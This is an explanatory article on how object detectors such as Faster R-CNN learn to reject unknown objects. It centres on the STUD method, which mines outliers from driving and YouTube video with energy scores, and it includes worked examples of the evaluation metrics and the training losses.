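# Learning to reject unknown objects from unlabelled video: how object detectors are trained to tell known classes from unknown ones

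## What happens when an object detector meets an object it was never taught?

An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object it finds in an image and gives it a class name, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The developers choose the list of class names before training. Pascal VOC, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has 20 classes, and the larger COCO collection has 80. The world contains far more kinds of object than that, so a detector in use will eventually encounter one that isn't on its list.

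An object is *known* if its class is one the detector was taught, and *unknown* otherwise. Research papers call these in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). The distinction depends on the detector, so a deer is unknown to a detector for road traffic but known to one for wildlife. Unknown objects may still appear in the training data. Driving footage, for example, shows billboards, traffic cones and street lights that nobody labelled. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents STUD (Spatial-Temporal Unknown Distillation), a method that uses such objects as training examples of the unknown.

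### From image to labelled boxes

STUD builds on the detector Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Faster R-CNN*. It is old by the standards of the field, but the survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls it a leading choice for driving, medical imaging and video surveillance. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) also used it as their main test detector in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. Faster R-CNN first marks regions that might contain an object, then gives each region a class in a second stage.

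The image passes through convolutional layers, which turn it into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds several hundred numbers describing the patch of image around it. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gives a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. A small network called the region proposal network slides across this grid, starting from nine reference boxes at every cell (three sizes, each in three shapes), or about 20,000 for the whole image. For each box it computes an "objectness" score and a correction to the box's position and size. Many corrected boxes cover nearly the same region, so the detector discards any that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one. Ren and colleagues then kept at most 300 per image. The remaining boxes are the *proposals*, regions that may contain an object but have not yet been assigned a class.

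The second stage comes from the earlier *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) and treats each proposal separately. It takes the part of the feature map under the proposal, pools it to a fixed size (7 by 7 cells, for example) and passes it through further layers. The result is a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that represents the contents of the box. One output layer uses this vector to compute refined box coordinates, and another uses it to compute a raw score for each of the K known classes and for a catch-all class called "background". The softmax function then turns the raw scores into K + 1 probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

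Finally, the detector drops every box whose class probability falls below a *confidence threshold*, removes duplicates and outputs the rest. Ren and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for the pictures in their paper. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually choose the value that gives the best accuracy on known objects, so unknown objects don't affect the choice.

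### Mislabelled or ignored

One way a detector can fail on an object it was never taught is to draw a box around it and give it a known class. Du and colleagues show a road-traffic detector labelling a deer as a pedestrian with high confidence. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) gave a photograph of elephants to a Faster R-CNN trained on the 20 Pascal VOC classes, which do not include elephants, and got "cow" at 0.96 confidence and "horse" at 0.93. Lee and colleagues report a giraffe detected as a horse, also at 0.96.

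A detector can give a deer a high pedestrian score because training rewards a high probability for the right class on labelled objects but places no constraint on the scores of a deer. If the deer's feature vector falls on the pedestrian side of the boundaries between classes, the pedestrian score is the highest, and the softmax can turn a moderate lead over the other scores into near certainty. The background class should prevent this, and for some things it does. Dhamija and colleagues separate "known unknowns", such as grass, trees and sky, which occur in the training images and which the detector can learn to ignore, from "unknown unknowns", which appear only in use. They consider it unrealistic to expect a background class to catch unknown unknowns, because the supply is endless and no dataset can sample it.

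The other failure is that the deer gets no box at all. It follows fairly directly from how developers train the two stages. Both rely on a measure of overlap called intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Ren and colleagues trained the region proposal network to treat a reference box as "not an object" if its overlap with every labelled box was below 0.3. An unlabelled billboard in a training image is therefore an example of what not to propose. The resulting score is called "objectness", which is slightly misleading because it measures whether something belongs to a labelled class rather than whether it is an object.

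The second stage also learns to treat unlabelled objects as background. Girshick drew background examples from proposals whose best overlap with a labelled object was between 0.1 and 0.5. When Ren and colleagues trained on COCO, they dropped the lower limit, so an unlabelled object far from any labelled one could also serve as background. This training does not suppress unknown objects completely. The detector's 300 proposals far outnumber the labelled objects in most images, and some of them land on unknown objects, which is how the detector comes to assign a class to a deer.

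Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, measured how often a detector misses unknown objects. They trained it on only the known classes of a driving dataset and ran it on photographs of unusual road hazards. A hazard counted as found if a box matched it, even if the box had the wrong class name. Even by this lenient standard, the detector found only 142 of 557 hazards in the RoadObstacle test set (25.5%) and 28.7% of those in LostAndFound. It found 60.9% in RoadAnomaly, a set of pictures from the web, but there it also produced 6,772 boxes that matched no hazard. When a detector misses an object entirely, the rest of the car's software has no box to react to, not even a misnamed one, and no sign that anything is missing.

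Both failures can occur in an image that the detector otherwise handles well. A street scene with three cars and a deer contains both known and unknown objects, so rejecting the entire image would discard three good detections. Research on image classification can accept or reject whole images because one label covers the whole picture. For detection, Du and colleagues pose the problem box by box. Given an image and a box that the detector has output, the task is to decide whether the object inside belongs to a known class.

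### Softmax confidence and the energy score

Making that decision takes a number that is different for known and unknown objects. The obvious candidate is the *softmax confidence*, the largest of the class probabilities, with low values meaning "reject". The elephants show the trouble with it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement that uses the raw class scores before the softmax. For class scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ the *energy score* is

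$$E = -\log\left(e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \dots + e^{f_K}\right)$$

A higher energy means the object is more likely to be unknown. In STUD's version for detectors, the sum runs over the K known classes and leaves out background. The table shows three boxes from an imaginary detector with three known classes. For simplicity, the confidences also leave out background.

| Class scores | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
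|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −8.0 |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | −2.7 |
| 3, −4, −5 | 0.999 | −3.0 |

For the first box, the sum is 2981.0 + 2.7 + 1 = 2984.7, whose natural logarithm is 8.0, so the energy is −8.0. For the second, the sum is 7.4 + 4.5 + 2.7 = 14.6, whose logarithm is 2.7, so the energy is −2.7. The second box is more doubtful by both measures. The third box has the first box's scores with 5 subtracted from each. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the confidence stays at 0.999, but the energy rises to −3.0, close to the second box's −2.7.

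Softmax confidence discards the overall level of the scores, which Liu and colleagues argue carries much of the useful information. They show that the logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the highest raw score. Known objects tend to have a low energy and a high top score, so the two partly cancel in the sum. In one of their examples, an image classifier gave a confidence of 1.0 to a picture of a known class and 0.99 to a picture from a separate dataset of house numbers, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

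Ordinary training lowers the energy of known objects because it raises the score of the correct class, which dominates the sum used to compute energy. It does nothing to raise the energy of unknown objects. If a deer gets a pedestrian score of 8, its energy will be about −8, the same as for a real pedestrian with that score, so energy will be no more useful than confidence for rejecting the deer.

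Developers turn the score into a decision by setting a *rejection threshold*, normally at the value that lets 95% of known detections through. Setting it requires only known objects. It is separate from the confidence threshold, which is applied first and determines which boxes the detector outputs. Only those boxes get an energy score and can be rejected.

### FPR95, AUROC and mAP

Researchers compare scores by running a detector on one set of images with known objects and another with unknown ones, then checking how well each score separates the two groups of detections. *FPR95*, the false positive rate, is the share of unknown detections that the system accepts as known when the threshold keeps 95% of the known ones, so lower is better. "Positive" here means known. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known detection scores as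 more familiar than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

In a small example, 20 detections of known objects have energies of −10 (ten detections), −6 (nine) and −3 (one), and five detections of unknown objects have energies of −8, −7, −5, −4 and −2. Accepting energies of −6 or lower keeps 19 of the 20 known detections, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five unknown detections, those at −8 and −7, so the FPR95 is 40%. The AUROC is the share of the 100 possible pairs of one known and one unknown detection in which the known one has the lower energy. The unknown detections at −8 and −7 each have ten known detections with lower energies, those at −5 and −4 each have 19, and the one at −2 has all 20. That makes 78 pairs, so the AUROC is 78%.

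Lee and colleagues describe both measures in terms of ranks. Each unknown detection's rank is the share of known detections that look at least as unfamiliar. In the example, the ranks are 0.5, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The AUROC is one minus their average, while FPR95 is the share of ranks above 0.05, so one measure can improve while the other gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy in an image classifier, the average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose by only one point. On one of the six, a set of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

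Neither number measures how well the detector still recognizes objects from the known classes. The field uses *mAP*, mean average precision, for that. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is its mean over all known classes.

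A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the real object by a set minimum, and scores depend heavily on that minimum. On COCO, Ren and colleagues' detector scored 42.1% mAP with a minimum overlap of 0.5, but 21.5% under COCO's own rule, which averages over minimums from 0.5 to 0.95. mAP is therefore mainly useful for comparing results under the same rule, such as a detector's scores before and after it is trained to reject unknown objects.

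### Rejecting a wrong label and finding the object

In an early robotics paper on the problem, *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), Miller, Nicholson and colleagues pointed out that a network with a closed list of classes has to choose one of them, whatever is in front of the camera. To address this, they ran the detector up to 42 times on the same image, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and averaged the class probabilities. If the average was spread over many classes, they rejected the box.

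They tested this on rendered indoor scenes in which 100 of the 182 kinds of object were unknown. At equal precision, recall of known objects improved by 12.3%. The effect on unknown objects is less clear. With each system at its best balance of precision and recall, the number of boxes with a known label on an unknown object rose from 18,331 to 32,034, partly because the 42-pass version accepted more boxes of every kind. Applying the same test to a single ordinary pass reduced the number to 12,638.

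Dhamija and colleagues were then the first to formally define the problem, calling it open-set object detection, and they introduced a protocol for testing detectors on objects outside their list of known classes.

Since then, research has split into two lines with different aims, which *Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. The first aim is to reject wrong detections, such as a box wrongly labelled "pedestrian". The second is to find unknown objects, which means putting a box around the deer and marking it "unknown" even if the detector would otherwise have missed it. STUD is designed for the first aim, and FPR95 and AUROC measure only that one. They don't measure whether the detector misses a deer entirely, which could lead to a collision even if the system rejects every wrong label.

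The second aim, finding every unknown object, is also harder to define because it depends on what counts as an object, whereas rejecting a label requires only the list of known classes. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) asks whether a car's tyres should count, and Ammar and colleagues raise the same question about trees, buildings and body parts.

Methods built for rejection find some unknown objects, but not many. Montoya and colleagues applied a range of these methods to several detectors and measured the share of labelled unknown objects that were both boxed and correctly marked "unknown". The average was about 14% for objects resembling the known classes, such as a zebra when "horse" is on the list. For the least similar objects, it was between 3% and 9%, depending on the type of method. The researchers think the confidence threshold may be the main bottleneck, and suggest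 lowering it so that more doubtful boxes reach the rejection step.

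## How can ordinary video supply examples of unknown objects?

Ordinary training leaves the scores of unknown objects unconstrained. One remedy is to include some unknown objects in the training, but someone would have to draw boxes around a large and varied collection of things outside the class list, as well as label the known classes. Du and colleagues avoid this work by using the billboards, street lights, trees and buildings that already appear in the training videos, in the same places and the same light as the labelled objects.

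For every known object in a video frame, STUD builds one artificial unknown, a feature vector blended from regions of nearby frames. Training then lowers the energy of the known objects and raises the energy of the artificial unknowns. Extracting unknowns from video this way is called "distillation" in the chemist's sense of separating a substance from a mixture, not the usual machine learning sense of training a small network to copy a large one.

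Ordinary training already uses a billboard as an example of background, but this constrains its scores only relative to each other. If the detector gives the billboard a background score of 15 and a car score of 8, the softmax makes "car" about a thousand times less likely than "background", and the detector has little left to learn from it. But the energy leaves out the background score, so it is still about −8, as low as for many real cars. STUD also uses the billboard in a second way, which acts directly on the level of the known-class scores.

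### From frames to candidates

STUD starts from a labelled key frame at time $t_0$ and draws $T$ reference frames at random from between $t_0 - R$ and $t_0 + R$. Du and colleagues use $T = 3$ and $R = 9$. They don't state the unit of $R$, but it is presumably frames.

How much time that covers depends on the videos. Du and colleagues trained on two collections, one of which is BDD100K, a large set of driving videos. Its tracking portion, described in *BDD100K* (2018), consists of videos of about 40 seconds with boxes at five frames per second, or roughly 200 labelled frames each. If $R$ counts labelled frames, every reference frame lies within 1.8 seconds of the key frame. A car at 50 km/h covers 25 metres in that time, so the reference frames mostly show the same stretch of street from a slightly different position. The other collection, YouTube-VIS, has 40 classes, many of them animals,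 and much shorter sequences. The training set used 67,861 frames from 2,388 of its videos, an average of 28 frames per video. For a key frame in the middle of such a video, the same setting covers about two thirds of the sequence.

In each frame, STUD keeps the region proposals whose objectness score is above a threshold, so the reference frames need no labels. But the region proposal network has learned not to propose unlabelled objects, so a billboard becomes a candidate only if the network proposes it anyway. This bias arguably helps with rejecting wrong labels, since the detector can only mislabel objects that get proposals. It also means that STUD can't collect examples of the objects the network overlooks, which the detector fails to box at all.

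The remaining proposals still include plenty of cars and pedestrians, along with patches of road and sky. STUD sorts them with the energy score, which it computes by passing each proposal's features through the detector's own classification layers. Within each reference frame, it ranks the $N_1$ proposals by energy and keeps proposal $j$ only if

$$40\% \le \frac{\text{Rank}(E_j)}{N_1} \le 60\%$$

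Du and colleagues want to use proposals with "mild" energy, neither low nor high, as unknowns. Low-energy proposals are probably known objects, so using them as unknowns would confuse the detector. Those with high energy are probably simple background, which the detector would quickly memorise without learning much about harder cases.

Suppose a reference frame has ten proposals. From lowest to highest energy, they show three cars, a shop sign, a street light, a billboard, two patches of foliage, a piece of road and a piece of sky. The filter keeps ranks 4 to 6, which are the shop sign, the street light and the billboard.

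### Distances, weights and the blend

STUD next measures how much each surviving candidate differs from each known object in the key frame. A small encoder network, made of two convolutional layers and an averaging layer, turns the features of each box into a new vector $\hat h$. The dissimilarity between known object $i$ and candidate $j$ is the squared distance between their encoded vectors:

$$s_{i,j} = \lVert \hat h_i - \hat h_j \rVert^2$$

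An exponential function turns these distances into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

This is the softmax function again, applied to distances instead of class scores. Finally, the artificial unknown for object $i$ is the weighted average of the candidates' features:

$$\hat o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, h_j$$

The average uses the original features $h$ because those are what the classification layers can process. The encoded versions only set the weights.

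Take one car in the key frame and the three candidates from the example, with invented distances of 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Candidate | Squared distance from the car | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop sign | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| Street light | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| Billboard | 2 | 7.39 | 0.63 |

The exponentials add up to 11.76, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. If the features were two numbers, such as (1, 4) for the shop sign, (3, 2) for the street light and (6, 1) for the billboard, the artificial unknown would be about (4.6, 1.7). It is closest to the billboard, but the other two also influence it.

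With three reference frames, STUD filters each frame separately, combines the remaining candidates into one list and applies the same formulas to it. Du and colleagues use several frames to capture a wider variety of objects, such as the trees, buildings and rocks that a car passes on a highway. But STUD doesn't track objects from frame to frame, so a billboard visible in all three frames can enter the average three times. If the filming car is waiting at a red light, the two extra frames may add very little.

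The formulas don't use motion or the order of the frames, so the candidates could in principle come from any image, including the key frame itself. Video is an easy source of frames with nearly the same surroundings as the known objects. A detector can't use surroundings alone to tell a car from an unknown object filmed on the same street, in the same light and through the same lens. Such an object should therefore make a harder and more useful training example than one from an unrelated picture.

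### When the average stops being an average

Du and colleagues blend several candidates because they expect a blend to represent a more diverse range of unknowns than any single object. Whether it does depends on the size of the distances. In the example, the billboard gets 63% of the weight. If the distances are 5, 10 and 20, the exponentials are about 148, 22,000 and 485 million, so the farthest object gets 99.995% of the weight and the average consists almost entirely of that object.

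The weights depend only on the gaps between distances. A gap of 10 makes one candidate's weight about 22,000 times another's. The gaps depend on the scale of the encoder's output, which is arbitrary. If the encoder's vectors all double in length, the squared distances quadruple, so 0.5, 1 and 2 become 2, 4 and 8. The billboard's weight then rises from 0.63 to 0.98, although the objects and their relative positions are the same. Methods that use exponential weights often divide the distances by a constant, called a temperature, to keep the gaps in a suitable range, but the published formula does not.

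Du and colleagues print the weights for only one example, a street scene with seven candidates, and those weights do not collapse. They are 0.22, 0.17, 0.17, 0.15, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07, where equal shares would be 0.14. The ratio between the largest and smallest weight implies that the farthest candidate's squared distance exceeds the nearest one's by only about 1.1. This is somewhat reassuring, but Du and colleagues don't report how the weights behave during training or across the dataset.

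If the weights are this even, each artificial unknown is close to the plain average of the candidates and nearly the same for every known object in the key frame. A full collapse onto a single candidate can have a similar effect, because one odd-looking object may be the farthest from all the cars at once. *BDD100K* reports 3.3 million boxes in 318,000 labelled frames, an average of about ten per frame. STUD therefore builds around ten artificial unknowns per key frame, but when most of the boxes are cars with similar features, the ten may be close to duplicates.

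The distance and weight formulas and the encoder design come from CycConf, an earlier method introduced by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *Robust Object Detection via Instance-Level Temporal Cycle Confusion*. Xin Wang is an author of both papers. CycConf has a different purpose, which is to help a detector recognise the same classes under new conditions, such as at night after training on daytime footage. For each object in one frame, it finds the most different proposals in another frame and averages them, because matching to a single proposal made training unstable. It then returns to the first frame and trains the encoder to make the original object differ from this average more than any other object in that frame does.

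Wang and colleagues also found flat weights, and they interpret their training as pushing the weights towards flatness. Their finding may not apply to STUD, which drops the reverse step. As published, STUD's training objective has two parts, the ordinary detection loss and a loss that separates known objects from artificial unknowns. The encoder can therefore learn only through the effect that the weights it gives candidates have on the second loss. That loss falls when the artificial unknown has a high energy, so training would favour an encoder that puts the weight on candidates that are easy to recognise as unknown. This conflicts with the aim of finding difficult examples, and it doesn't specifically train the encoded distance to reflect differences between classes. Du and colleagues don't discuss how the encoder learns, so it is hard to know how much this matters in practice.

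### Dissimilar objects that are not unknown

STUD measures each candidate's distance from one known object at a time, so a large distance from a car shows only that the candidate probably isn't a car. It could still be a pedestrian or a bicycle, which look very different from a car but are among the eight classes that the BDD100K detector is trained to recognise. If a pedestrian replaced the billboard in the example, at the same distance of 2, the detector would learn to treat a blend that is 63% pedestrian as unknown.

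CycConf did not have this problem. Wang and colleagues wanted to mix objects of all kinds so that the detector would learn what they have in common, so it didn't matter if the object most different from a car was a pedestrian. STUD uses the same distance to find unknown objects, which it was not designed to do. Comparing each candidate with every known class and using the smallest distance would suit that goal better. As the method stands, only the energy filter keeps out other known classes.

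Even with a good energy score, the filter can select the wrong proposals, because it keeps the middle fifth of the ranking regardless of what the frame contains. Suppose a busy junction yields 50 proposals, 30 of them on known objects, and all 30 correctly receive lower energy scores than the rest. The filter keeps ranks 21 to 30, which are all known objects. On an empty road with 50 proposals and only two cars, the middle of the ranking may be patches of asphalt and hedge, the simple background that the filter was supposed to remove.

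How often either happens depends on how many proposals reach the filter, which depends on the objectness threshold. Du and colleagues don't give a value for it, but Wang and colleagues used 0.8 in CycConf. A threshold that strict would leave mostly known objects, because objectness scores tend to be higher for the labelled classes. With a loose threshold, hundreds of background regions would reach the filter, and the middle fifth would contain fewer cars and more hedges.

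The energy score is also least reliable when training begins. Du and colleagues describe training a randomly initialised detector together with the mining, and their algorithm lists no warm-up period. An untrained classifier with eight classes gives every proposal scores close to zero, so every energy is close to −log 8, about −2.1. Ranking the proposals by energy then puts them in an essentially random order, and a given car is as likely to be selected in the middle fifth as a given billboard. The mining becomes selective only once the detector has learned to give cars high scores.

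Du and colleagues expect the two components to improve each other. Better unknowns help the detector separate the energies of known and unknown objects, and a wider separation makes the filter more accurate. This seems plausible for unknown objects that already have somewhat higher energies than known ones. But the loop can also reinforce the detector's confident mistakes, because the filter relies on the same energies that the method is trying to correct. If a deer in the training footage has as low an energy as the real pedestrians, the filter discards it as a probable known object. The unknown objects whose energies most need correcting are therefore the least likely to be used. Meanwhile, a distant or half-hidden pedestrian with low scores may fall in the middle of the ranking and contribute to an artificial unknown.

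If STUD draws its reference frames from the labelled BDD100K frames in these experiments, those frames already have boxes around their cars and pedestrians. Discarding every proposal that overlaps one of those boxes would be a more direct way to remove most of the known objects, without using the energy. Du and colleagues describe no such step. Leaving it out allows the same procedure to run on unlabelled reference frames.

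### A blend in feature space

Even when every candidate is a genuine unknown, the mining produces a list of numbers with no corresponding image. No real object is a mixture of 63% billboard, 23% street light and 14% shop sign. A person can't look at an artificial unknown to check whether it is sensible, as they could with a photograph of a deer.

A weighted average with positive weights also can't be more extreme in any direction than the candidates it combines. If the candidates' features surround those of the cars, the average may fall among the car features, and the detector would then learn to reject features like those of a car.

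Blending makes the method more forgiving in one respect, because a blend of two familiar objects can look much less familiar than either. Suppose the classifier has two classes, car and pedestrian, and gives a car the scores 8 and 0 and a pedestrian the scores 0 and 8. Both objects have an energy of about −8. If they are blended equally at the network's last layer, where scores are a linear function of the features, the blend has scores of 4 and 4. Its energy is −log(2e⁴), or about −4.7, and this higher energy makes it look less familiar.

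In general, when the averaging takes place just before the last layer, the energy of a blend is never lower than the weighted average of the energies of the features in it, because energy is a concave function of the scores. This rule is only a rough guide for STUD, which appears to blend earlier because its encoder uses 3 by 3 convolutions, which need a grid of features as input. Still, the rule suggests that a stray pedestrian in the blend does limited harm as long as other kinds of object share the weight. If nearly all the weight falls on the pedestrian, the detector learns to treat a real pedestrian's features as unknown.

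The same property raises a doubt about what the detector learns. A blend of several objects may look unfamiliar simply because it mixes weak traces of many things, with no strong signs of any one. A deer is a single object, and its features may strongly resemble a pedestrian's. A detector that learns to give blends a high energy may therefore still give a deer a low one. Only tests on real unknown objects can show whether it does.

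### What "in the wild" means

Du and colleagues' experiments with STUD appear to use no separate pool of raw footage, although their paper's title ends with "from Videos in the Wild". The algorithm takes only the labelled dataset of known objects as training data, and they note that STUD and the methods they compare it with all used the same training data.

The dataset sizes also suggest that, for both BDD100K and YouTube-VIS, the reference frames come from the same annotated videos as the key frames. The BDD100K experiments used 273,406 frames for training and 39,973 for validation. According to *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (2020), the tracking portion of BDD100K has about 278,000 labelled training frames in 1,400 videos and 40,000 validation frames in 200, so the experiments used nearly the whole labelled set. The official validation labels for YouTube-VIS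 are not public, so Du and colleagues held back the last 597 training videos for evaluation and trained on the other 2,388.

The word "unlabelled" therefore applies to the objects, and only relative to the detector's list of classes. BDD100K also has segmentation labels, which mark out regions of an image instead of drawing boxes. The code of Vis4D, a computer vision library, lists their classes, which include "billboard", "street light", "traffic cone", "building" and "vegetation". Du and colleagues give several of these as examples of unknown objects. The dataset's set-up guide, *PREPARE DATASET*, lists these labels with their own set of 10,000 images, separate from the tracking images. In the frames that STUD uses, a billboard has no box because the box labels are for a detector with eight classes, which don't include "billboard".

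Using the annotated videos lets a developer who already has labelled video apply the method without collecting more. It also limits what the experiments can show, because Du and colleagues did not test two other sources of reference frames. The first is the unlabelled video between labelled frames. The formulas require labels only in the key frame, so a developer who labels one frame every few seconds could take reference frames from the gaps. BDD100K would allow this, since its cameras recorded 30 frames per second and the annotators labelled one in six. The second source is raw footage from other cities or other cameras, which would be a bigger step and might bring in unknowns that the detector can recognise by the change of scenery.

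Mining can use only objects that appear in the footage. Dhamija and colleagues call these "known unknowns". If none of the 1,400 videos shows a deer, STUD can't learn from one, and the detector will reject deer only if what it learned from blends of street furniture and trees carries over to animals.

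## How is a detector trained to reject unknown objects?

Training uses outliers, examples that stand in for unknown objects, to change the detector's scores. STUD does this with the second part of its training loss, which separates the energies of known objects from those of outliers. This part comes from VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis), an earlier method with the same first author. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) derived it in *VOS* for outliers generated from the features of known objects, but it works the same way for outliers from any source.

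### From counting mistakes to a logistic loss

VOS aims to give every known object a negative energy and every outlier a positive one. The most direct loss would count the mistakes, adding one for each known object with an energy above zero and one for each outlier with an energy of zero or less. (The formula printed in the VOS paper has these conditions the wrong way round, but the final loss is correct.)

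Training can't use the count itself. It changes the network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, and a small change in energy usually leaves the count exactly where it was. VOS and STUD therefore use a smooth substitute. STUD first converts the energy into a probability that the object is known:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta E}}$$

The slope $\theta$ is a single number that STUD learns along with the rest of the network. An energy of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a very negative energy gives nearly 1, and a very positive one gives nearly 0. This is logistic regression with the energy as its only input, and the loss is the usual one for sorting examples into two groups:

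$$L_{\text{uncertainty}} = \underset{\text{known}}{\text{mean}}\,(-\log p) \; + \; \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{mean}}\,(-\log(1-p))$$

VOS replaces the slope with a small two-layer network to allow a more flexible relationship. It also learns a weight for each class in the energy sum, because some classes are much more common than others.

Suppose that the second box in the earlier energy table is an outlier, the first is a known object, and the slope is 1. The exponentials of the known box's scores add up to 2984.7, which gave an energy of −8.0. With this slope, $p$ is that sum divided by the sum plus one, or 2984.7/2985.7, which is about 0.9997. For the outlier, which has an energy of −2.7, the sum is 14.6, so $p$ is 14.6/15.6, or about 0.94. The known box adds 0.0003 to the loss and the outlier adds 2.75, so nearly all the loss comes from the outlier.

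Training therefore mainly raises the outlier's energy. A small increase in that energy lowers the loss by 0.94 times the increase, while a small decrease in the known box's energy lowers the loss by only 0.0003 times the decrease. Once the outlier's energy is well above zero, raising it further has little effect on the loss. At an energy of 3, the outlier's loss is only 0.05.

Raising an object's energy means lowering its known-class scores. The highest score falls the most, because its exponential is the largest term in the sum. If the outlier is a deer with a pedestrian score of 8 and low scores for every other class, training lowers almost only the pedestrian score, which is the one that would cause the detector to label the deer a pedestrian. The energy is positive only when the exponentials add up to less than 1, which requires every known-class score to be negative.

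### Balancing rejection and detection

The total loss is the detection loss plus the new one, multiplied by a weight $\beta$:

$$L = L_{\text{detection}} + \beta \, L_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Du and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for STUD on BDD100K and 0.02 on YouTube-VIS. At 0.05, the outlier in the example adds about 0.14 to the total.

The two losses need not conflict in principle, because the classification part of the detection loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores, and the new loss adjusts that level. In practice, both losses act on the same layers, so reducing one can increase the other.

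Developers have to choose $\beta$, even though Du and colleagues call the VOS loss "hyperparameter-free". When Du and colleagues trained STUD on BDD100K and tested it with COCO images as the unknowns, raising $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.05 improved FPR95 from 63.5% to 52.2%, but raising it to 0.06 worsened FPR95 to 57.4%. The mAP on known objects stayed between 30.2% and 30.5% for all five values they tried, so within this range $\beta$ affects rejection far more than ordinary detection.

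### The decision in use

After training, the detector computes $p$ for each box it outputs. It accepts the box as known if $p$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$ and rejects it otherwise. Accepted boxes keep their class names and coordinates. This takes one pass through the network, while the dropout method of Miller and colleagues takes more than one.

The loss puts the boundary between known and unknown at $p = 0.5$, but developers normally choose $\gamma$ so that 95% of known objects pass, and this value can be far from 0.5. In the earlier example, an energy threshold of −6 kept 19 of the 20 known detections. With a slope of 1, that corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.9975. The detector would then reject a box with an energy of −2.7, even though its "probability of being known" is 0.94.

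STUD trains with one outlier for every known object, and the value of $p$ depends on this ratio and on how difficult the outliers are, so the 0.94 is not the chance that a real object on the street is known. The decision depends on how a box compares with known objects.

As long as the slope is positive, $p$ falls whenever the energy rises, so ranking boxes from highest to lowest $p$ gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest energy. The learned slope therefore can't change the AUROC or FPR95 of a finished detector. If it helps, it does so by changing what the network learns during training.

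### Other losses for the same outliers

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the energy score, used a different loss when they trained image classifiers with outliers. Their squared hinge loss has two margins. A known object adds the square of the amount by which its energy exceeds the lower margin, and an outlier adds the square of the amount by which its energy falls short of the upper one. Known objects below the lower margin and outliers above the upper one add nothing, so the loss doesn't push their energies any further. If the margins were set at −7 and −1 for illustration, the known box in the example would add nothing and the outlier would add 1.7², or about 2.9. Suitable margins depend on the scale of the class scores, so developers have to find them by trial and error.

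Another option is to give the detector an "unknown" class, alongside the K known classes and background, and train it with the outliers as examples of that class. The table compares these options on BDD100K, with COCO as the source of unknowns. VOS and STUD used different lists of known classes (ten and eight, respectively), so results can be compared only within each method.

| Loss | STUD: AUROC | STUD: mAP | VOS: AUROC | VOS: mAP |
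|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 85.67 | 30.5 | 86.87 | 31.3 |
| Logistic without the learnable slope | 83.15 | 30.1 | – | – |
| Squared hinge | 74.32 | 30.2 | 83.47 | 29.5 |
| Extra "unknown" class | 59.40 | 30.8 | 85.91 | 30.1 |

In the STUD experiments, a detector trained without outliers reached an AUROC of 73.75 using the energy score alone. The hinge loss barely improved on this, and the extra class did much worse. The learnable slope raised AUROC by 2.5 points, which is probably a real effect because the full method's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs.

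Du and colleagues say the extra class performs poorly because it makes classification harder. This explanation doesn't fit their results well, because the version with the extra class has the highest mAP of the four.

A better explanation seems to follow from the arithmetic. With a slope of 1, the logistic loss for an outlier is the same as if the outlier belonged to an extra class whose score is fixed at zero, so training can reduce the loss only by lowering the known-class scores. An ordinary extra class has its own score, which training can raise instead, so the known-class scores, and therefore the energy, can stay unchanged. The same can happen when ordinary training teaches the detector that a billboard is background.

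A detector with an extra class for unknown objects has to recognise each new one by its resemblance to the training outliers. STUD's outliers are blends of things like billboards and trees, and a giraffe may not look much like them. A detector trained with the energy loss can reject the giraffe simply because no known class gets a high score.

This still doesn't explain why the extra class did so much better in VOS, where it came within a point of the logistic loss on BDD100K and within 3.5 points on Pascal VOC. One possible reason is that VOS places its outliers around the edges of every known class, so an extra class trained on them may cover more of the space where unknown objects appear. Du and colleagues also don't state which score they used to judge the extra-class version of STUD. The 59.40 is good evidence against combining an extra class with STUD's blends, but weak evidence against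 extra classes in general.

### Training outliers as background

Developers could also label the outliers as background. This needs no new loss or class, and ordinary training already does it to every unlabelled object that a proposal covers. If it works, the detector draws no box around the deer. For software that discards rejected boxes, the result is the same as a rejection. But a car that could slow down for an unidentified object loses the information that something is there.

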